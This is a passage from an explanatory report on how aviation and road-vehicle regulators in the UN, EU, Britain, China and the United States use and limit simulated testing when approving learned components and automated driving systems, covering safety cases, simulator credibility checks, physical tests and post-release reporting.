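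The committee's approach, as its members have described it, adds a development process for the learned component, with requirements for its training data and operating conditions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a similar approach in its 2024 guidance. A developer first defines the learned component's operational design domain (ODD), such as the range of approach angles, light and weather in which it must find a runway. The developer must then show that the data cover this domain and represent it fairly. The developer must also keep the final test data separate from the training data and estimate how well the measured performance will hold across the domain.

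Simulated images have to meet the same standard as real ones. If a developer fills a gap in the fog data with computer-generated fog, someone has to show that the network responds to it as it would to real fog. Even good coverage of the operational design domain (ODD) doesn't show how the network will behave outside it, since underspecification means that networks with equal scores can behave differently there.

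EASA therefore also expects the system to monitor whether its inputs are still within the ODD. This is sensible, but approval then depends on a monitor that may work as poorly as the one Dario and colleagues tested on runway images.

The 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them. It leaves advanced automation, in which the system acts largely by itself, for later. In November 2025, EASA proposed a first set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which did not yet provide an established route to approval. The consultation was open until February 2026, with further proposals to follow for particular areas of aviation.

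### Calculation in place of structural tests

EASA has accepted simulation for much longer as evidence that an aircraft's structure is strong enough. Its rules for large aeroplanes allow structural analysis only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for similar structures. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to run tests.

As computer models improved, manufacturers proposed replacing more of these tests with simulation. In 2020, EASA consulted on a draft memorandum about what they should consider when doing so. *Simulation Supporting Certification*, from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, quotes the draft as saying that such methods are now affordable for practically every applicant. Although NAFEMS has an interest in wider use of simulation, it expects the large final tests of safety-critical parts to remain, such as the test in which engineers deliberately release a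 fan blade inside a running jet engine.

NAFEMS thinks simulation will more often help engineers choose what to test physically. If a bus has dozens of points where seats attach to the floor, engineers can use a model to predict which one will carry the greatest load, then test that one. The model has to rank the loads correctly, which is easier than predicting each one exactly. NAFEMS doubts that the method works as well for automated driving, because it may not be obvious what makes a situation difficult for the software. An engineer may expect a crowded junction to be the worst case when the software has more trouble with a particular shadow on an empty road.

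### Do autonomous systems in open settings qualify?

In the accepted uses of simulation, the question was narrow enough for engineers to list what the model had to represent, and they had real measurements to compare it with. There was also some protection if the model was wrong. Hospital staff provided it in the insulin trials, and in aircraft structures it comes partly from a safety factor, which normally requires the structure to carry 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service.

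Parts of an autonomous car meet these conditions well. Engineers understand braking, can measure it on wet and dry roads, and can leave extra distance in case the model is slightly wrong. A simulation of stopping distance could reasonably replace many track tests for a car similar to ones they have already measured.

Simulated evidence is harder to rely on for perception than for structural loads. A small error in a wing model usually produces a small error in the calculated load, which the safety factor can absorb, but a small difference between a real and a simulated image may change whether a neural network detects a pedestrian at all. It also isn't clear what a safety factor of 1.5 would mean for a detector.

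The whole task of driving on public streets is even harder to simulate, because nobody has a complete list of what the model must include. The UVA/Padova team had an unusually favourable problem, with decades of physiology research to draw on and 26 parameters for each patient, but its first simulator still underestimated the most urgent danger. A simulated street also has to represent other drivers. An automated system in a more controlled place, such as a train on a fenced line, is closer to the cases regulators have accepted.

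Developers of autonomous cars can still follow the FDA's example by using simulation to show that a car is ready for trials with a trained safety driver on particular streets, rather than ready to drive without anyone on board. Those trials can then expose errors in the simulator, as the human trials did for insulin. However, a safety driver offers weaker protection than hospital staff, because the driver may have only a second or two to notice a problem and respond. Even with the simulated pump stuck at full rate, the unusually sensitive patient took more than half an hour to reach the limit for low glucose, which would give hospital staff time to intervene.

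## How do road vehicle regulators deal with the limits of simulation?

Most road vehicle regulators accept simulated tests of an automated driving system (ADS) only alongside other evidence. They inspect how the manufacturer works, require a written argument that the system is safe, look for physical tests that support the simulated ones, and collect reports once the vehicles are in use. The United States asks for much less evidence before release and relies on recalls afterwards.

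### Two versions of the UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted regulations for fully autonomous driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations of this kind. There are two versions because the forum works under two treaties.

UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Most of them require an authority to approve a vehicle type before it can be sold, and members recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Its technical content is largely the same as that of Regulation No. 185 but, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026)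 explains, each country decides whether and how to put it into national law.

Reports differ on when the rules take effect, and adoption is easily confused with entry into force. A United Nations (2026) treaty notice dated 30 July 2026 sets the timetable for Regulation No. 185. Members have six months from that date to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the Regulation enters into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027.

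GTR 26 has no such date. Twelve members of the forum, including China, the EU and the United States, voted on 24 June to enter it in a global registry, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), part of an online database of vehicle regulations. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. A country is then expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, or to explain in writing why it can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GTR 26 doesn't bind carmakers in a country until that country finishes the process.

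Both versions cover systems that perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain (ODD). They contain provisions on handing control back to a person, so they also apply to cars whose driver may read or watch a film on the motorway but must take over when asked. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), however, describes them as rules for fully driverless vehicles.

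### The maker's organisation and its argument

An authority can't examine every line of a driving system's code or every scenario the maker has run. The UN rules therefore require the maker to have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from design until the last vehicle leaves service. Assessors audit these procedures. They might ask who decides that a simulated failure is harmless, and whether that person also has a release deadline to meet.

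The maker must also submit a safety case. Inside Global Tech describes its parts as claims, arguments and evidence, which together have to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. One small piece of a safety case might look like this:

- **Claim:** the car won't hit a child who runs out from behind a parked car if a competent and careful driver would have avoided her.
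- **Argument:** the detector recognises the child in time, the software commands full braking, and the brakes stop the car within the remaining distance.
- **Evidence:** recorded images of children for the detector, simulated runs for the braking decision, and track tests for the stopping distance.

This format uses simulation for the part of a claim it can support, which in the example is only the braking decision. An assessor can see that the claim also depends on other evidence. Engineers can also use the format to record the domain assumptions they have noticed, such as how fast a child runs or how well the tyres grip.

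Two voluntary standards give makers more guidance on what to look for. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards in systems that work as designed, while the older ISO 26262 covers malfunctions such as a failed sensor or a short circuit. ISO 21448 traces its hazards to a specification that is incomplete or wrong, or to a system that performs too poorly to carry it out. Engineers then look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that turn these insufficiencies into dangerous behaviour, such as a low sun for a camera that performs poorly in glare.

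ISO 21448 is one of the few documents in this field that treats a bad specification as a hazard in itself. It leaves engineers to set their own acceptance criteria.

UL 4600 is a standard for the safety cases of products that operate without human supervision. The American standards organisation UL first published it in 2020, with Philip Koopman as its main author. It contains long lists of topics that a safety case has to address, including many that engineers have overlooked in the past, and it calls for an independent assessment. It does not prescribe a driving test or a passing score.

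The most useful idea in UL 4600 for handling the limits of simulation is the safety performance indicator, a measurement that can show a claim in the safety case is false. Suppose a maker claims from simulated tests that its detector misses fewer than one in 10,000 pedestrians within 30 metres. The maker can check recordings from cars in service to measure the actual rate. If the rate is one in 2,000, the claim is wrong and so is the simulation behind it, even if no car has hit anyone.

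### When a simulator counts as evidence

The UN rules require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. A toolchain is the set of linked programs, such as models of the road, sensors and car, that produces a simulated test. GlobalAutoRegs lists this requirement among amendments dated 10 June 2026, two weeks before the vote.

The forum had already developed a fuller method for judging credibility in earlier guidelines, and the EU wrote a version of it into law in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The EU version asks about five properties of a simulation: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the particular driving system and its ODD. The maker's work falls into roughly five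 steps:

1. **Manage the toolchain.** The maker records which version of the simulator produced which results, shows that the staff are competent to use it, and traces where the input data came from.
2. **Describe it.** The maker states the simulator's purpose, assumptions and known limits, and assesses how much harm a wrong result could do and how heavily the safety argument relies on it.
3. **Check its calculations.** Engineers look for programming errors and numerical errors in the simulator, then vary its inputs to find out which ones affect the results most.
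4. **Compare it with measurements.** The maker chooses what to compare, such as stopping distance or the range at which a camera detects a person, and how close the match has to be. It checks individual models first, then combinations of them, and finally the complete toolchain.
5. **Estimate the remaining uncertainty.** The maker works out how far the simulated results could still be from reality and allows a safety margin for it.

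The authority reviews this file and can test the complete toolchain itself. Stronger evidence is appropriate when more depends on the model, as in ASME's V&V 40 for medical devices.

The last two steps can change a test result. Suppose a maker compares simulated and real braking on wet asphalt and finds that the stopping distances differ by up to 2 metres. In one simulated scenario, the car stops 1.5 metres short of a pedestrian. This would count as a pass without the comparison, but the real car could travel up to 2 metres further and hit the pedestrian, so the maker has to repeat the scenario on a track or make the car brake earlier.

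The separate comparisons in step 4 matter because errors can cancel out. If a simulated camera detects pedestrians too early and the simulated brakes are too weak, the simulated car may still stop where the real one does. That match will disappear in a scenario where the pedestrian is easy to see.

Criteria like these would have called for measuring Schiaparelli's sensor flag at ESA. They might not have revealed the parachute motion missing from the simulation, because a maker can declare only the limitations it knows about. The EU method also sets no general figure for accuracy. The maker proposes and defends its own, and an authority with little experience of simulation may find it hard to object.

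The UN regulation on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, covers simpler systems in which a human driver remains responsible for the car at all times, but it also has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains.

### Physical tests and reports from the road

Validation under the UN rules combines virtual tests, track tests and tests on real roads. Regulators also audit the maker's analysis of scenarios to see whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions, according to Inside Global Tech. On the track, an assessor can stage some of the scenarios the maker has simulated and check whether the car behaves as it did in simulation. As in Fremont's experiments, a handful of such runs can expose serious errors in a simulator but can't establish that it is accurate for thousands of other scenarios.

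Deciding what the scenarios must contain can be difficult, even for familiar hazards such as animals. In May 2026, Sentient Futures, an animal advocacy organisation, proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". An annex to the rules already listed animal behaviour in as much detail as the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists, but GlobalAutoRegs reports that some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. They put the question off to a later meeting.

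After release, the maker must monitor its vehicles and report significant safety events to the authority, and the vehicles must record data. GlobalAutoRegs describes a May 2026 amendment that made visual recordings mandatory from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. At 50 km/h, the 7 seconds before the event cover 97 metres, which is enough for most collisions. The recording is less helpful when a car waits half a minute at a school bus before moving off, because the wrong prediction or the wrong answer from a remote agent may have come before the recording begins.

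Crashes are rare, so regulators are also looking for warning signs that occur more often. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a study that tested whether simple measurements could distinguish crashes from normal driving, using data from human drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time left before a collision scored 0.832, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Both measurements worked well for human drivers, but an automated car that never follows too closely may have quite different warning signs, such as unnecessary stops, which these measurements wouldn't reveal.

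### What the UN rules leave unfinished

Regulators have begun a second phase of work on the rules, with draft amendments due by January 2029. The agenda, as listed by GlobalAutoRegs, points to gaps in the current rules. It includes remote assistance, priority vehicles and "road safety agents", a category that would naturally include police officers directing traffic. Waymo's cars had trouble with all of these in 2025 and 2026. A British paper suggests that regulators may need new requirements for what a car does when it expects remote help and doesn't get it, as happened in the San Francisco blackout.

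Another British paper compares what the Regulation requires with what assessors have to check. It found that some requirements have no specific assessment provision, so a maker has a legal duty but the text doesn't tell an assessor how to establish whether the maker has met it. It also found assessment provisions with no matching requirement. The paper lists aligning the two parts, simplifying the assessment provisions or removing them as possible responses.

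Japan has raised the question of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from reading the camera images to choosing the manoeuvre. These systems can be more flexible and depend less on detailed maps, but Japan notes in its paper that engineers have trouble understanding the model's decisions, reproducing its behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. A safety case can't easily divide such a system into a detector, a braking decision and brakes, as in the example of the child. The maker therefore has to rely more on tests of the whole car, and simulating those tests requires realistic images.

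Separate official guidance is meant to help manufacturers and authorities interpret the Regulation. Officials discussed nearly 60 changes to this guidance at a single meeting in July 2026. They aim to adopt it in March 2027, probably about two months after the Regulation enters into force.

### Europe, Great Britain and China

In 2022, without waiting for the UN, the EU adopted a regulation that lets authorities approve fully automated vehicles. As first adopted, it covered three uses: carrying people or goods within a fixed area, driving between fixed hubs, and automated parking. These restrictions make simulation easier to trust, because a manufacturer can measure one shuttle route in a level of detail that would be impossible for every road in Europe.

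Unusually, the EU text also gives an indicative numerical limit of one death per ten million hours of operation for services comparable to existing transport. By the rule of three, a maker would need 30 million hours without a death to show by driving that it meets this limit. That would take 1,000 vehicles running day and night nearly three and a half years.

Great Britain has chosen not to use such a number. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government decides whether to authorise a vehicle as self-driving, in addition to ordinary type approval. The vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without human control or monitoring. The Act defines "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence.

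Under the Act, the government must also publish a statement of safety principles. These must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for roads to become safer overall. The draft principles of 2026 describe how such a driver behaves and set no numerical targets. An assessor can apply a behavioural standard to a single simulated run, but not a target death rate. The behavioural standard is harder to apply in cases like the slow cyclist and the double yellow lines, where careful and competent people would do different things.

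The Act is stronger on what happens after authorisation. A company remains legally responsible for how the vehicle drives, and it commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds relevant information. The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and special inspectors can investigate incidents to find their causes rather than assign blame. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

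China is preparing mandatory national standards. It told the UN working party in January 2026 that its national regulation builds on the draft of GTR 26 but adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The added detail would make it easier for two laboratories to reach the same verdict, but it could also encourage makers to design cars for the listed tests, as happened in an extreme form in the Volkswagen case. Meanwhile, the government has approved individual models for limited conditions. In December 2025 it issued the first two permits for cars that let the driver stop watching the road. One car is restricted to particular roads in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h, and the other to particular roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h.

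### The United States: release first, recall later

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no federal official approves a car before it goes on sale. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall if the car turns out to have a safety defect. None of these standards covers how an ADS drives, so a driverless car with ordinary controls can meet them all without anyone in the federal government having seen a test of its driving. Some states fill part of the gap by requiring permits, which is how California could bar Waymo from its freeways.

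Vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals usually need an exemption because some standards assume a human driver. NHTSA now grants a maker an initial authorisation suited to what its system can currently do, perhaps at low speed in a small area, and can widen or change the terms later. This resembles the way the FDA let insulin software proceed from simulation to small supervised trials. NHTSA's process applies only to vehicles that need an exemption.

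The agency is also amending the standards themselves. Its proposals in the first half of 2026 concerned gear displays, windscreen wipers, tyre placards and brakes in vehicles without manual controls. These changes would remove obstacles to building such vehicles, but they wouldn't add tests of how the software drives.

NHTSA depends heavily on crash reports for evidence about driving. Makers and operators reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and the end of 2025, and 787 involving driver assistance. By July 2026, the agency's follow-up had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. Crash reporting can reveal failures that no simulator included, but it reveals them on public roads. A recall remedy may also rest on simulated tests that outsiders can't see, which is one reason NHTSA's query about Waymo's school-bus fix matters.

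In March 2026, NHTSA began work on the first federal performance requirements for ADS. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the effort is meant to address road mishaps. The agency expects to identify driving skills that it can assess with objective, practicable and repeatable tests, as well as measures that predict safety. It will start by asking for public comment, so a binding standard is probably years away.

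US law makes it hard to copy the UN approach. A federal safety standard must "be stated in objective terms", and Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* says a safety-case requirement would be a standard "like no other". A test of whether a car hits a mannequin is objective, but the judgment that a 500-page safety argument is convincing depends on who reads it. A regulator limited to objective tests loses much of the coverage a safety case could offer, because the argument may cover thousands of scenarios and the mannequin test covers only a few.

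Congress could change this. The SELF DRIVE Act, which a House panel advanced in February 2026, would set safety standards and override state laws on autonomous vehicles (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026). In May, a House committee voted 62 to 2 for a transport bill that would create the first federal framework for automated commercial vehicles (Holland & Knight, 2026). At midyear, Covington still considered the path to a comprehensive federal framework uncertain (*Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear*, 2026).

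### Which device addresses which limit?

The legal devices differ in which weakness of simulated testing they address, and none covers its weakness completely:

| Limit of simulated testing | Main legal device | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator error | Credibility assessment, with track and road tests for comparison | Conditions nobody has measured, and no general figure for sufficient accuracy |
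| Missing scenarios | Audit of the maker's scenario analysis, road tests, reports from service | No way to show that the list is complete |
| Wrong specification | Safety case, comparison with a careful and competent driver, recalls | Assumptions nobody wrote down, and cases where good drivers disagree |
| Wrong application of a rule | Duty to obey traffic law, incident investigations, recalls | No agreed test of judgement, and UN work on priority vehicles and remote help still to come |
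| Change after approval | Safety management system, control of software updates, monitoring in service | No settled threshold for when an update needs a new assessment |

The methods for dealing with the first two limits can work before release. When software applies a rule wrongly, the error usually becomes apparent only after release, because authorities have no standard test for it. They could add paired scenarios, like those with the broken-down and queueing vans, to their track tests.

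The last row will probably cause the most practical difficulty, since driving software changes every few weeks. Requiring new approval for every update would lead makers to postpone safety fixes, but if no update needed it, a release like the one that made Waymo's cars pass school buses could reach a whole fleet without an outside check. UN rules on software updates already require makers to assess whether a change affects an approval. The Netherlands has proposed an additional audited management system for AI, partly to avoid approving each updated model again. Regulators would then rely even more on the maker's own procedures.

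### Evidence chosen by the developer

Critics of safety cases object that the maker writes the argument, designs the simulator, selects the scenarios and picks which results to present. Nancy Leveson has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they should try to show that it is unsafe instead.

The worst known example comes from military aviation. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case should have revealed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they had left about 40 percent of the identified hazards open. An independent adviser had raised no effective objection.

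Regulators reply that they audit the maker, can ask for physical tests and receive reports after release. Great Britain can also prosecute a company that hides safety information. These checks are worthwhile, but their value depends on what the auditors look for. A July 2026 proposal for the UN guidance would delete an expectation that makers actively develop their staff's competence through structured training, and focus instead on whether training plans exist and are kept up. An auditor can verify a plan much more easily than competence, but plenty of paperwork did not make the Nimrod safe. Authorities would get better evidence by choosing some of the simulated scenarios themselves, after the maker has fixed the software version.

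The American bill has drawn a more basic version of this complaint. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told a congressional hearing that the draft SELF DRIVE Act didn't require makers to submit their safety cases routinely to the government, according to Smart Cities Dive. Unless a company shares its safety case, nobody outside can check it for weak arguments.

### Vague standards

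"Competent and careful" is hard to test because two authorities could watch the same simulated run and disagree on whether a careful driver would have slowed down sooner. Members of the 1958 treaty recognise each other's approvals, so a maker could seek approval from the most lenient authority and then sell the car in many countries.

Officials working on the UN guidance treat the phrase as a general comparator that doesn't depend on any technology. They want each maker to explain how it applies the standard and to allow for national differences. At the June meeting, the international associations of carmakers and suppliers praised the safety-case approach for ensuring a high level of safety while leaving room for innovation. US state vehicle administrators, in comments from AAMVA (2026), also supported performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

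The defence is reasonable, since a fixed list of tests would leave out most driving situations. But makers can have flexibility without each authority interpreting the standard alone. The forum has set up workshops, running until November 2028, where authorities can compare how they apply the rules. Publishing the simulated scenarios on which they disagreed would be a good start, because a record of decided cases would gradually clarify the phrase, much as court rulings clarify vague laws.

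### The public as test subjects

If simulation can't show whether a car is safe, its first years on the road are partly an experiment, and unlike the patients in the insulin trials, the people around the car haven't agreed to take part.

Supporters answer that delay also leads to deaths. Gus Bilirakis, who chairs a House subcommittee, defended the SELF DRIVE Act by describing autonomous vehicles as a tool to save lives by reducing human error, Bloomberg Government reports. This is a good argument for a fleet with a record like Waymo's on injury crashes, but not for a new company with no record, which still has to show that its cars are safer than the drivers they replace. Motoring clubs and motorists' organisations have been cautious. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, published by their international federation, the FIA, calls the UN rules the beginning of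 an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

Staged release is a partial answer because a small fleet on a few streets exposes fewer people to errors the simulator missed. Most of the other proposals concern information. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) reports that in October 2026 NHTSA proposed a standard for cyan lamps that identify automated vehicles, citing a survey in which more than 80 percent of drivers wanted to be able to recognise such vehicles. Manufacturers would not have to fit the lamps.
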